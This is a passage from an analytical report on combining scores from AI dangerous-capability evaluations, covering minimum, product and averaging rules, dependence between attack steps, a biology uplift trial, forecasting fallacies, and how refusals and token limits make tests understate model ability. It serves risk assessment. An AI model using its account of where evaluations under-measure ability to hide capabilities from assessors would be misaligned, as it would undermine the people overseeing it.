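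The best-known use of partial compensation is the United Nations' Human Development Index, which combines health, education and material wellbeing. *Improving the Measurement of Human Development* (2010) proposed replacing the index's arithmetic mean with a geometric one, and the UN did so that year (Anand, 2018, *Recasting Human Development Measures*). The idea was that the less a country has of something, the more it benefits from an improvement. Critics complained that the new formula made Africa look much worse than it should. NYU DRI's *What the new HDI tells us about Africa* defended the index, arguing that people should judge a method by its principles rather than by whether they like the results. The same argument supports choosing the rule for combining capability test results before anyone sees them.

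Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, applied the power mean to the scores of OpenAI's GPT-5 on ten cognitive abilities. GPT-5 scored zero on one of them, storing long-term memories. The arithmetic mean of the ten scores was 58 out of 100, the geometric mean was 16 and the harmonic mean was 0.

The geometric mean of any set of scores that includes a zero is zero. This one came out at 16 only because Fourati replaced zeros with a millionth to avoid that result. The choice of replacement affects the answer: with ten scores and one zero, a replacement a thousand times larger would roughly double the mean, and one a thousand times smaller would halve it. Anyone who uses a geometric mean for capability scores therefore has to defend the number they substitute for zero, and it is hard to see what evidence could settle that choice.

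Fourati considers the pure minimum too sparse to be practical, since it changes only when the weakest ability improves. This is a fair objection to using it as an index of general progress, but it has less force for a chain of necessary steps, where overall capability does not rise until the weakest step improves. He also proposes averaging the results over all values of p from −1 to 1, which gives GPT-5 a score of 24. In a threat assessment, that would amount to averaging two assumptions, that the attacker needs a step and that the attacker can partly make up for lacking it, when the assessor should be finding out which is true.

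Intermediate means can also make a chain look more likely to succeed than it is. The geometric mean of the power-company scores is 0.47, which looks like a nearly even chance, but four independent steps with those chances would all succeed only 5% of the time. The geometric mean ranks threats in the same order as the product when their chains are the same length, but it may not when the lengths differ.

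### Where an average belongs

Repeated tests of one ability are the clearest case for averaging. They fit a model described in the OECD's handbook, which treats each indicator as an unknown underlying quantity plus an error. The best estimate is then a weighted average that gives less weight to noisier indicators. Taking the minimum or maximum would be a mistake, because noise tends to make the lowest result too low and the highest too high. But the model assumes that the errors are independent. If two tests use the same faulty automatic grader, averaging them won't remove the errors they share.

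An average can also describe inputs that trade off within a step. For example, a burglar cutting open a safe can make up for poor tools with more time, up to a point. The handbook warns that the weights in such an average represent trade-offs, not importance. Weights of 0.6 for tools and 0.4 for time mean that two extra points for tools are worth three for time. An assessor who chose 0.6 because tools "matter more" has assumed that trade-off without checking it.

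Averaging over attackers is fine too. If half of the people who might try the eavesdropping route have a 70% chance of success, like the cleaner, and half have a 20% chance, like the con artist, then a randomly chosen one would succeed 45% of the time. But that average would understate the risk if the cleaner is the one likely to try.

Changing the weights doesn't make the average suitable for combining the steps of an attack. With 70% of the weight on the power company's weakest step and 10% on each of the others, the result is 0.31. If the other three scores rise to 1, it becomes 0.37, although the attack still can't succeed more than one time in ten. Across alternative routes, the average falls whenever someone lists another bad one. The three good ways of stealing the file average 0.8, and adding the hopeless attempt to defeat the encryption lowers this to 0.625, even though an extra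 option doesn't make the thief worse off.

The average also depends on how the assessor groups the steps. *Selecting Uncertainty Calculi and Granularity* (2013) points out that averaging operators are not associative, unlike the standard operators for AND and OR. Suppose an assessor treats the first three steps of the power-company attack, which average 0.8, as one stage, "take over the network". Averaging that stage with the 0.1 for shutting down the equipment gives 0.45, while averaging all four steps at once gives 0.625. With a threshold of 0.5, grouping the steps would change the verdict.

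### Needing some of the steps but not all

Some threats fall between AND and OR because the attacker needs a certain number of interchangeable things. Fault-tree engineers use a *voting gate* for this. *BFL* (2022), a paper on a logic for fault trees, defines it as a gate that passes on a failure when at least k of its N inputs fail. According to *Availability Analysis of Redundant and Replicated Cloud Services with Bayesian Networks* (2023), engineers usually use it to model groups of redundant components.

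Suppose four managers each hold a share of a vault's code, any k shares open the vault, and a thief's scores for getting the shares are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.1. If the scores are levels of capability, the combined level is the kth highest score. If they are independent probabilities, the thief's chance of opening the vault is the probability of getting at least k shares.

| Shares that open the vault | As levels | As chances |
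|---|---|---|
| Any 1 | 0.9 | 0.995 |
| Any 2 | 0.8 | 0.911 |
| Any 3 | 0.7 | 0.544 |
| All 4 | 0.1 | 0.050 |

Raising the alarm when the model passes any three of the four tests is appropriate only if the parts are interchangeable. The rule would suit a vault that opens with any three of its four key shares, but not a power company where an attacker who has mastered only the first three steps still cannot shut anything down.

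An assessor whose software lacks a voting gate can build one from AND and OR gates. *Analytic Methods to Calculate Fault Trees with Loops* (2016) writes "two out of three" as three pairs joined by an OR: A and B, or A and C, or B and C. This works when the parts are scored as levels, but with probabilities, treating the pairs as independent routes overstates the chance of success because the pairs share parts. If the thief has a 50% chance of getting each part, the chance of getting at least two of the three is 50%, but applying the "at least one" formula to the three pairs gives 58%.

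### Adding up expected harm

*Expected harm* is the average loss over everything that might happen, and the assessor calculates it by adding:

**expected harm = sum over routes of (number of attempts × chance of success × loss)**

If thieves try to steal cash by one route ten times a year, with a 0.3 chance of success and a $10,000 loss per success, the expected annual loss is $30,000. If they also try to steal jewels by another route once a year, with a 0.1 chance of success and a $1 million loss, that adds $100,000, for a total of $130,000. The maximum of the two chances is the 0.3 for cash, even though the jewels account for most of the expected loss. A threshold for releasing a model could reasonably depend on either whether somebody can succeed, for which the maximum is useful, or how much loss to expect, which requires the total.

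Adding the damage from two routes is a mistake if both lead to a loss that can happen only once. *Cost-damage analysis of attack trees* (Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga, 2023) describes a factory where an attacker can stop production either with a cyberattack or by breaking in and blowing up the production robot. The cyberattack causes $200,000 of damage and the bombing $310,000. Doing both still causes $310,000, because the attacker can't stop production twice.

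Failed attacks can also do harm. In the same example, an attacker who forces the door and gets no further still does $10,000 of damage. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga mention robbers who wreck a cash machine with explosives but get no money. A calculation that counts only completed routes leaves this harm out, however carefully the assessor chose the rule for success.

### Checks for a proposed rule

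An assessor can test an inherited scoring formula by changing the inputs in ways that should have an obvious effect. The table shows this test for the power-company attack, treating the scores as independent probabilities.

| Change | What should happen | Minimum | Product | Geometric mean | Arithmetic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.10 | 0.050 | 0.47 | 0.625 |
| The last score drops to 0 | Falls to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 |
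| The attack needs a fifth step, with a score of 0.9 | Falls slightly | 0.10 | 0.045 | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| The assessor splits the 0.1 step into parts with chances of 0.4 and 0.25 | Stays the same | 0.25 | 0.050 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| The testers add a second test of the third step, with the same score of 0.7 | Stays the same | 0.10 | 0.035 | 0.51 | 0.64 |

The arithmetic mean fails every check. The geometric mean passes only the zero check, and it can make an attack look easier when the attacker has more steps to complete.

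The minimum fails when the assessor splits the weakest step. If a step scored 0.1 is split into two steps scored 0.4 and 0.25, the attack is no easier, since 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.1, but the minimum more than doubles. This wouldn't happen with true capability levels, because an attacker who can't manage the whole step must be unable to manage some part of it. If splitting a step changes the minimum, the scores are probably chances of success, and the assessor should multiply them.

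The product is wrong when it counts the same ability twice, which is an easy mistake to make because test suites often contain several tests of one ability. Averaging the tests within each step before multiplying across steps fixes this. If the attacker must do the same thing twice, such as opening two identical locks, counting it twice may be correct. Jhawar and colleagues note that plain AND/OR logic ignores how often an action occurs, which makes it a poor fit for such attacks.

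The checks are reversed when any one route is enough. If one way of stealing the file becomes certain to work, the theft should become certain. The maximum and the "at least one" rule both give 1, while the arithmetic mean rises only from 0.625 to 0.65. Adding a duplicate route should not change the result. It doesn't change the maximum, but it does raise the result of the "at least one" rule. Under that rule, five slightly reworded versions of a single route with a 0.3 chance give 0.83, so a list of routes can produce a high estimate just because it is long.

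Finally, the scores need to be on a suitable scale. Taking the minimum or maximum requires only that a higher score on one step means greater ability than a lower score on another. The biology results for Mythos 5.1 don't meet even this condition, so calling the lowest of them the weakest link would be meaningless until someone put them on a common scale.

Averages also require equal intervals between grades. Suppose an assessor grades two abilities in bands from 1 to 4. One model gets 1 and 4, which averages 2.5, and another gets 3 and 3, which averages 3. If each band stands for ten times the ability of the one below, the grades become 1 and 1,000 for the first model and 100 and 100 for the second. The averages are then 500.5 and 100, which reverses the ranking. The minimum ranks the second model higher on both scales.

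Scores should be multiplied only if they are probabilities of success. A model with no knowledge of a subject will still score about 0.25 on a multiple-choice test with four options, and multiplying by that score would assume the attacker has a 25% chance of completing the step. If experts have not converted the scores into probabilities, the assessor can still sort them all into the same few levels and use the minimum and maximum, but multiplying them would give a number that could be mistaken for a probability.

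## Allowing for steps that succeed or fail together

Multiplying conditional probabilities gives the exact chance of completing a route, however its steps are linked. For three steps A, B and C:

**P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)**

Capability tests rarely supply these conditional figures. They usually give the success rate at B among everyone who tried it, including people who would have failed at A. Multiplying these unconditional rates treats the steps of an attack as independent, which they often aren't.

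Suppose half of all intruders can write working exploit code and half can spread through a network unnoticed. If the two skills were independent, 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of intruders could do both. But people who are good at one tend to be good at the other. If 80% of those who can write the exploit can also spread unnoticed, 0.5 × 0.8 = 40% of intruders can do both.

Dependence has the opposite effect if either skill is enough by itself. The chance of having at least one skill is P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B), so when dependence raises the chance of having both, it lowers the chance of having at least one by the same amount. Here that chance falls from 75% to 60%, because intruders who lack one skill usually lack the other too. Positive dependence therefore makes success more likely than the product when a threat needs every step, and less likely than the result of the "at least one" formula when it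 needs only one route.

Dependence can also be negative. A reliable exploit may be noisy, so intruders who get in with it are more likely to be noticed afterwards. The product of the steps' success probabilities then overstates the chance of completing the chain.

### Limits that hold whatever the dependence

An assessor who knows nothing about how the steps are linked can still put limits on the answer. The mathematician Maurice Fréchet derived them in 1935, building on George Boole's work in the previous century:

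**AND: max(0, p₁ + … + pₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ P(every step succeeds) ≤ lowest p**

**OR: highest p ≤ P(at least one succeeds) ≤ min(1, p₁ + … + pₙ)**

The upper limit for AND holds because a chain can't succeed more often than its hardest step. The lower limit comes from adding up the steps' failure rates. If four steps each fail on 5% of attempts, and no two fail on the same attempt, then 20% of attempts fail and 80% succeed.

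| Four chances | All succeed: limits | All succeed: independent | At least one: limits | At least one: independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.1 | 0 to 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.9 to 1 | 0.995 |
| 0.95 each | 0.80 to 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.95 to 1 | Almost 1 |
| 0.5 each | 0 to 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.5 to 1 | 0.94 |
| 0.1 each | 0 to 0.1 | 0.0001 | 0.1 to 0.4 | 0.34 |

Dependence between steps hardly matters for the power company, because the last step limits the whole chain's probability to 0.1 at most. It matters much more when four steps each have a probability of 0.1. Multiplying them gives 0.0001, but if the steps succeed or fail together, the chain's probability could be as high as 0.1, a thousand times greater.

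The probability that every step on a route succeeds can't be higher than the probability of its least likely step, however much the steps depend on each other. A minimum below the threshold for concern therefore rules the route out. A low product doesn't, because the true probability can be higher than the product when steps tend to succeed together. With several routes, the cautious estimate is the sum of their upper limits rather than the highest of them, since three routes that can each reach 0.2 might together reach 0.6.

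The limits also work on a tree. The bank robber had a 0.6 chance of sneaking in, a 0.3 chance of breaking in and a 0.5 chance of opening the vault. The chance of getting in by at least one method is between 0.6 and 0.9. Combining that with the vault gives a chance of success between 0.1 and 0.5. Assuming independence gave 0.36, which looks precise only because it ignores the uncertainty about how the steps depend on each other.

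### A mixture of attackers

The most common reason for positive dependence is probably that attackers differ. Suppose half of them have a 0.9 probability of success at each of four steps, the other half have a 0.1 probability, and the steps are independent for any given attacker. Someone who tests a random sample of attackers will find a success rate of about 0.5 at each step, and multiplying these rates gives 0.5⁴ ≈ 0.06.

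The skilled attackers complete the chain with probability 0.9⁴ = 0.656, and the unskilled ones with probability 0.1⁴ = 0.0001. The average is 0.33, more than five times the product.

Conditional probabilities give the same answer. The chance of passing the first step is 0.5. Nine in ten of those who pass it are skilled, so their average chance of passing the second step is 0.82. Nearly everyone who reaches the third step is skilled, so the chance of passing is 0.89 there and 0.90 at the fourth step. Multiplying 0.5 × 0.82 × 0.89 × 0.90 gives 0.33. If the four steps were separate routes, the chance that at least one worked would be 0.67, compared with 0.94 if the routes were independent.

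The assessor should multiply the success rates for the steps within each group of attackers, then average the results across groups. Averaging each step across the groups before multiplying loses the information about which attackers succeed at which steps. Reporting the groups separately is also useful, because the minimum of the averaged rates, 0.5, is a valid upper limit for an attacker picked at random, but the skilled half have a 0.656 chance of completing every step.

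A mixture of attackers can also make the product of the average success rates too high. Suppose an attack needs both programming and laboratory work. Half the attackers are programmers, who have a 0.9 chance of succeeding at the programming and a 0.1 chance at the laboratory work. The other half are biologists, whose chances are the reverse. Each step has an average success rate of 0.5, so the product is 0.25, but every attacker has only a 0.09 chance of completing both steps. An assessor therefore needs to know whether the people who are good at one step are also good at the others, and testing each step on a different sample of people can't show that.

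Targets can cause dependence too. A company that neglects its security is likely to be weak at several steps, and a careful one may block every route. If one AI model assists with the whole attack, a misunderstanding early on may spoil everything that follows. (Test scores may also rise and fall together merely because the tests share an error.)

### A trial with three laboratory tasks

Few studies report both the success rate for each step and the number of people who completed every step. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports both, so its trial is a good check on the rules for combining results.

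The 153 participants were novices, mostly undergraduates, who were assigned at random to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet, but not AI tools. The other 77 could use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology requests. All participants had 39 four-hour laboratory sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They received safety training and a short course on using language models, but nobody taught them the laboratory techniques or told them which materials to use. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each participant was in.

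The main outcome was success at three core tasks that model producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants had to keep human cells alive and growing through three transfers (cell culture), assemble two pieces of DNA without errors (molecular cloning), and make a harmless virus (virus production). Five people in the internet group (6.6%) and four in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three.

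The paper gives the difference and the ratio between the groups for each task, and the rates follow from those. For virus production the difference is 6.3 percentage points and the ratio 1.535, so the internet group's rate is 0.063 ÷ 0.535, or about 11.8%, and the AI group's is about 18.2%. The same calculation for the other tasks gives these figures:

| | Internet | Internet and AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
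| Cell culture | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 |
| Molecular cloning | 18.4% | 15.6% | 0.85 |
| Virus production | 11.8% | 18.2% | 1.54 |
| Product of the three rates | 1.2% | 2.0% | 1.62 |
| Minimum | 11.8% | 15.6% | 1.32 |
| Average | 28.5% | 34.2% | 1.20 |
| **Completed all three** | **6.6%** | **5.2%** | **0.79** |

Under all three rules, the AI models appear to have helped, but the actual completion rate was slightly lower with AI. Little can be concluded from this reversal because the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of completion rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI either cutting completions by three quarters or more than doubling them. Every ratio in the table is inside that interval.

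The levels are more informative. In both groups, the observed rate lies between the product and the minimum. Multiplying predicts about one completion in the internet group, which had five, and about two in the AI group, which had four. The minimum is about twice the observed rate in the internet group and about three times the observed rate in the AI group. The average is far too high for both.

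### Who completed what

Part of the product's error comes from the trial's design. Participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could attempt virus production, so the 11.8% for virus production already reflects the failures at cell culture. Multiplying it by 55.3% counts those failures twice. Of the 42 people who passed cell culture, 9 succeeded at virus production, a conditional rate of 21%. Using this rate raises the prediction for the internet group to 2.2%, and the same correction gives 2.8% for the AI group.

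That still leaves a gap, because the people who produced the virus were also unusually likely to have succeeded at cloning. If success at one task had been unrelated to success at the other, about two people in each group would have done both. Five of the nine virus producers in the internet group did, and four of the 14 in the AI group. The virus task came with ready-made DNA, so people could attempt it even if they had failed at cloning. The link must have come from something else, such as skill, persistence or time.

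Attendance was one such cause. Of the 25 participants who left early or missed too many sessions, only four succeeded at cell culture, compared with 91 of the other 128. But attendance can't be the whole explanation, because only 22% of the 64 people in the internet group who attended regularly succeeded at cloning, far below the five in nine among the virus producers. Hong and colleagues also found that statistical models predicted the results much better when they included a separate skill level for each participant.

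These counts show that the comparison between the groups is fragile. The AI group had more virus producers, but fewer of them had also succeeded at cloning. If two more of them had, the AI group would have had the higher rate, 7.8% against 6.6%.

Because there were so few completions, Hong and colleagues also fitted a model that pooled all five tasks in the trial, including a preliminary pipetting task and a later measurement task. The model is similar to the mixture of attackers, but it uses a continuous range of skill instead of two groups. They estimated that AI access multiplied the chance of completing the three core tasks by 1.32 (95% credible interval 0.69 to 2.35), with a 78% probability that the effect was positive. For a typical new task of this kind, the estimate was 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62).

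Hong and colleagues chose this analysis after the trial, and its extra precision comes from assuming that the effects on different tasks are similar. A modest benefit is still a better guess than the small harm suggested by nine completions. It also fits their finding that, for 21 of the 22 intermediate stages they tracked, a larger share of the AI group reached the stage.

The planners had allowed for some dependence. They assumed a correlation of 0.40 between success at cell culture and at virus production. If two steps have chances p and q and correlation ρ, the chance of both is:

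**P(both) = pq + ρ × √(p(1 − p) × q(1 − q))**

They expected 53% of the internet group to succeed at cell culture, 58.5% at cloning and 42% at virus production. Multiplying these rates gives 13% for all three tasks, and allowing for the correlation raises that to 19%. Only 6.6% actually succeeded at all three, mainly because the expected rates for cloning and virus production were more than three times the actual rates. Dependence between steps matters, but an assessor with limited time may do better to check the estimates for the hardest steps.

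### Judging a chain as a whole

People are not good at judging the chance of a whole chain directly, so asking experts for it is an unreliable way to avoid the arithmetic. In *On the subjective probability of compound events*, Bar-Hillel (1973) had participants choose between gambles, some depending on a single event and others on a series. Their choices suggested that they judged a series by the chances of its parts, and so overestimated the chance that every event would happen and underestimated the chance that at least one would. For example, ten independent routes with a 10% chance each may all seem unpromising, but there is a 65% chance that at least one will work.

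*Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities* (Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny, 2013) investigates why people overestimate the chance that several events will all happen. In the first experiment, 29 students learned what share of the marbles in each of five boxes were solid and what share were striped. They then estimated the chance of drawing, for example, a solid marble from one box and a striped marble from another. On average their estimates were 17 or 18 percentage points too high. More practice with the boxes made the students better at ranking the combinations but did not reduce the overestimate.

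A weighted average that leaned towards the lower of the two chances best described most participants' estimates. With a weight of 0.8 on the lower chance, chances of 0.5 and 0.8 give 0.56, when the correct answer is 0.40. Unless the two chances are equal, such an average always exceeds the lower one, which is the upper limit for AND. In a second experiment, Nilsson and colleagues found that people made better estimates when they could see the separate probabilities.

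The order of the questions also matters. In an experiment reported in *The Probabilities of Unique Events*, 39 people estimated the chance of one event, of another, and of both together. On 56% of trials, the three estimates could not all be correct, however the events were related. This happened more often when the question about both events came first (62%) than when it came last (51%). It therefore makes sense to ask experts about the separate steps first, keep those answers in view, and check any estimate for the whole chain against the Fréchet limits.

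### The multiple-stage fallacy

Dividing a chain into steps introduces a bias in the opposite direction. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican presidential nomination. He put the overall chance at about 2%, nearly the same as the chance of getting six heads in six coin flips, in an article that Hot Air's *Donald Trump's six stages of doom* (2015) excerpted. Trump won the nomination, and Silver later wrote that "we basically got the Republican race wrong", as Business Insider's *NATE SILVER* reported.

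Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for his warnings about AI, called this kind of mistake the *multiple-stage fallacy*. In his account, quoted in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (Kaufman, 2016), forecasters multiply unconditional probabilities instead of conditional ones. Even when they try to condition on the earlier stages, they adjust their estimates too little, because imagining Trump winning the early contests is less persuasive than watching him win them. They also overlook other ways to get past a stage, and they favour middling probabilities, so anyone can make an event look unlikely by listing enough stages.

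Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, made the last point numerically in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. If people put each stage near 50%, the probability of an outcome that needs all n stages comes to about 1 in 2ⁿ. If any one of n routes is enough, it comes to about 1 minus 1 in 2ⁿ. With six stages or routes, the results are about 1.6% and 98%, whatever the subject. Soares's own estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe was 77% when he divided the argument into three stages and 69% when he divided it into six.

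Yudkowsky had used Kaufman's estimate of whether cryonics would work as a bad example. Kaufman replied that each of his probabilities assumed the earlier stages had gone well, and that he had no motive to add extra stages because he had wanted cryonics to work. He accepted that it is hard to imagine earlier successes vividly enough. He also admitted that his first version had so many "other" categories that together they gave a 75% chance of failure. But he defended the method, pointing out that businesses routinely estimate, with fair success, what share of potential customers will get through each stage to a purchase.

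Kaufman noted that Yudkowsky's case rested on only two examples. Silver's forecast is weak evidence by itself, since events with a 2% chance sometimes happen. The formula for multiplying conditional probabilities is correct, so the dispute is about whether people can estimate those probabilities accurately.

This was the issue in a later argument over AI risk. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog put the chance of catastrophe at 2.6% by multiplying the probabilities of five stages, and said he was explicitly conditioning each on the earlier ones. *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* replies that saying so is not enough. Its example is someone who estimates humanity's chance of surviving advanced AI one year at a time and settles on 99% for each year because that feels reasonable. Over a century, this implies a 63% chance of extinction, which the person never judged to be plausible.

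Joe Carlsmith, whose report Soares was criticising, made the most useful suggestion for capability assessments. He replied that some arguments do need several unrelated things to go right, and that multiplying their probabilities is then appropriate. But if a common cause links the stages, he said, the forecaster should make that cause a premise and estimate its probability directly. For Trump, the premise might have been that he was a very effective campaigner, and the forecaster would have separately estimated the chance that he would win even if he wasn't.

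For the power company, the premise could be that its security is poor. Suppose one company in five is badly defended, and an attacker has a 0.9 chance of succeeding at each of four steps against those companies and a 0.2 chance against the rest. The average success rate per step is 0.34, and multiplying it across the four steps gives 1.3%. Calculating the chance for each kind of company separately, then averaging the results weighted by their numbers, gives 13%, and about 99% of the successful attacks are on badly defended companies. The estimate then depends mostly on how many companies are badly defended, which an assessor can investigate.

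## Allowing for test error in the lowest and highest scores

The calculations so far treat each score as correct, but test scores contain error, and the minimum and maximum are especially sensitive to it. Suppose a model's true score is 50 out of 100 on each of ten tests, and each test has a random error with a standard deviation of 5, so about two thirds of the measured scores fall between 45 and 55. On average, the lowest of the ten measured scores will be about 42 and the highest about 58.

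If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, then:

**expected lowest score = true level − c × standard deviation of the error**

The expected highest score is the same distance above the true level. The multiplier c grows with the number of tests:

| Number of tests | c | Expected lowest score | Expected highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 47.2 | 52.8 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 44.2 | 55.8 |
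| 10 | 1.54 | 42.3 | 57.7 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 40.7 | 59.3 |

The lowest score will therefore tend to fall as a developer adds more tests, even if the model hasn't changed. If an attacker needs a level of 45 at every step, this model is good enough for all ten steps, but there is an 82% chance that at least one of its scores will be below 45.

Errors of this size are common. If a model can solve half of all tasks of some kind, its score on a test of 100 such tasks will average 50%, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. On a test of 12 tasks, the standard deviation is 14 points, so a short test is more likely than a long one to produce the lowest or highest score.

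The bias is greatest when the true levels are close together. If one ability is truly at 20 and the rest are at 50, the ability at 20 will almost always get the lowest score, and that score will be right on average. It therefore helps to check whether the scores differ by more than chance would explain. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) studied a similar problem in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, which is about measuring how unequally a model performs for different groups of people. They showed that the measured gap between the best and worst groups tends to be too large, and that the variance of the scores is, on average, the true variance plus the average error variance. An assessor who knows roughly how noisy each test is can estimate the true variance by subtracting the average error variance. For the ten equal abilities, the variance of the scores averages 25, all of it from error, so the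 corrected variance averages zero. When Lum and colleagues applied a similar correction to results from a standard income dataset, differences between groups that had looked statistically significant no longer did.

### Any one test or every test

Statisticians have two designs for drawing one conclusion from several tests. In a *union-intersection* test, which goes back to Roy (1953), in *On a Heuristic Method of Test Construction*, one supporting result is enough. In an *intersection-union* test, every result must support the conclusion. Berger (1980), in *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling*, proposed this for products such as upholstery fabric, which a buyer should accept only if it passes separate tests of strength, colourfastness and fire resistance. (Statisticians usually cite his 1982 version.)

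The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gives medical examples of both in *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022). A burn treatment could count as effective if it speeds healing or reduces scarring. A migraine drug may have to relieve both the pain and the patient's most bothersome other symptom.

The right design for an AI threat depends on the threat's structure and on whether the assessor wants to rule the threat in or out. In the table, a test is positive if the model reaches the level of concern.

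| Conclusion | Results needed | Design | Mistake that more tests make likelier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule in a conjunctive threat | Every test positive | Intersection-union | Missing a real threat |
| Rule in a disjunctive threat | One test positive | Union-intersection | False alarm |
| Rule out a conjunctive threat | One test negative | Union-intersection | False reassurance |
| Rule out a disjunctive threat | Every test negative | Intersection-union | Failing to clear a harmless model |

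Test error is most dangerous when an assessor is ruling out a conjunctive threat, because it seems safe to conclude that an attack needing ten steps can't work if the model fails one. Suppose the model is capable of all ten steps but has a 10% chance of failing each test by accident. The chance of at least one false failure is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%, so an assessor who accepts any single failure as proof will wrongly clear about two capable models in three.

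When a threat needs only one route, it is also a mistake to raise the alarm after any single success. If the AI can't complete any of ten routes, and each test independently has a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

Requiring every test to agree avoids this build-up. Berger argues that a buyer can accept a fabric that falls below some standard only if the test for that standard makes a mistake. If each test wrongly passes a substandard fabric at most 5% of the time, the buyer will accept a bad fabric at most 5% of the time, however many tests there are and however their errors are related. The rate is highest when the fabric only just misses one standard and is excellent in every other way. For a conjunctive threat, the equivalent is a model that falls just short at one step and excels at all the others. When an assessor is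 ruling out a disjunctive threat, the hardest model to catch is one with a single route that is barely open. In less extreme cases the error rate is lower, and *Familial inference* (2022) describes such tests as generally conservative.

Requiring every test to come out positive makes real threats easy to miss. *Power* is the chance that a test detects an ability the model really has. If five tests each have 80% power, all five will come out positive for a capable model only 0.8⁵ = 33% of the time. Even with two tests the figure is 64%, and the FDA suggests raising the power of each to about 90%. Kroc and Olvera Astivia similarly write that when a test has a separate pass mark on each subscale, each added subscale makes the whole test worse at telling the target groups apart. They recommend setting the pass marks jointly.

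Four positive tests and one negative may leave the assessor unable to rule the threat in or out. The FDA warns that failing to demonstrate an effect does not show that there is none, since the trial may have been too small. An assessor who counts every threat not ruled in as ruled out will wrongly clear the 67% of capable models that the five tests miss.

### When tests share their errors

The figures of 65%, 40% and 33% assume that the tests err independently. Tests often err together because they share software, an automatic grader or unhelpful instructions. This is separate from whether an attacker's steps succeed or fail together in the real world. The table shows the results if half or all of each test's error rate comes from a single fault that affects every test at once. The last row is for a disjunctive threat with two open routes, where each route's test has a 10% chance of missing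 it.

| | Independent errors | Half shared | Fully shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one false failure in ten tests | 65% | 45% | 10% |
| At least one false success in ten tests | 40% | 25% | 5% |
| All five tests detect a capable model | 33% | 50% | 80% |
| Both open routes are missed | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Shared error improves the first three figures because ten tests with a common fault have fewer separate chances to go wrong. It worsens the last figure because the second test no longer catches what the first one missed. Ten negative results are therefore much less reassuring if one bad setup could have produced them all.

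Shared error also reduces the bias of the lowest score. If half of the error variance in the ten tests at 50 is shared, the expected lowest score rises from 42.3 to 44.6. But the scores may then all be wrong in the same direction, even when they agree closely.

### Why capability tests err on the low side

*p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach* (Rubin, 2026) emphasises that statistical error rates cover only random error. They assume that the researchers designed the test properly, collected the data correctly and used a suitable analysis. When that isn't true, a wrong conclusion can be considerably more likely than the stated rate. Capability tests have many errors in design, data collection and analysis, and most of them lower the score.

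A model may fail a task it can do because the instructions were poor, a tool broke, its safeguards made it refuse, or it ran out of computing budget. Scores can also be too high. Gekker and colleagues point out that a model may solve a task from memory if a supposedly unknown software flaw was in its training data. Lenient graders and lucky guesses also raise scores. But it is generally much easier to fail a long task by accident than to complete it by accident.

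The best recent measurements concern computing budgets. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a study led by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), gave six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 much more room to work than usual. They measured the budget in *tokens*, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and ran each model ten times on each task. This is how much the average score rose when they went from a typical published budget to their own limit:

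| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (work at a computer's command line) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
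| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the first two benchmarks varied widely, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems. Still, the unevenness matters for anyone who uses the minimum score. Suppose a model's true score is 60 on each of five abilities and the threshold for concern is 50. If the testers give it an ample budget on four tests and a smaller one on the fifth that lowers its score by 12 points, the scores are 60, 60, 60, 60 and 48. The minimum is then below the threshold only because the fifth test had the tightest budget.

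Letting the models submit more answers also raised performance, by between 6 and 17 points depending on the benchmark. This probably overstates the gain for some users, because McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as solved if any submission was correct, and a person who can't recognise the correct answer benefits less from extra submissions. An attacker writing exploit code can often find out which version works by running it.

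Hacking tests seem especially prone to understating ability. McFadyen and colleagues examined ten models on 71 hacking challenges, and all ten were still improving at 50 million tokens per attempt. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* uses a limit of 2.5 million so that models can be compared over time, but acknowledges that this "artificially lowers success rates". The six longest tasks would each take an expert more than eight hours. Under the limit, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt but fell short on the sixth. Without the limit, it solved the sixth every time too. Its lowest score on the six tasks therefore reflected the token limit, not a missing skill. AISI also found that recent models benefit disproportionately from higher limits, so a limit that was adequate for last year's model may understate the ability of this year's model more.

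Refusals and poor elicitation can create a false bottleneck in the same way, particularly if they affect some subjects more than others. A model's safeguards may block the most alarming step of an attack but not the routine ones, which makes the alarming step look like the one the model is least able to do.

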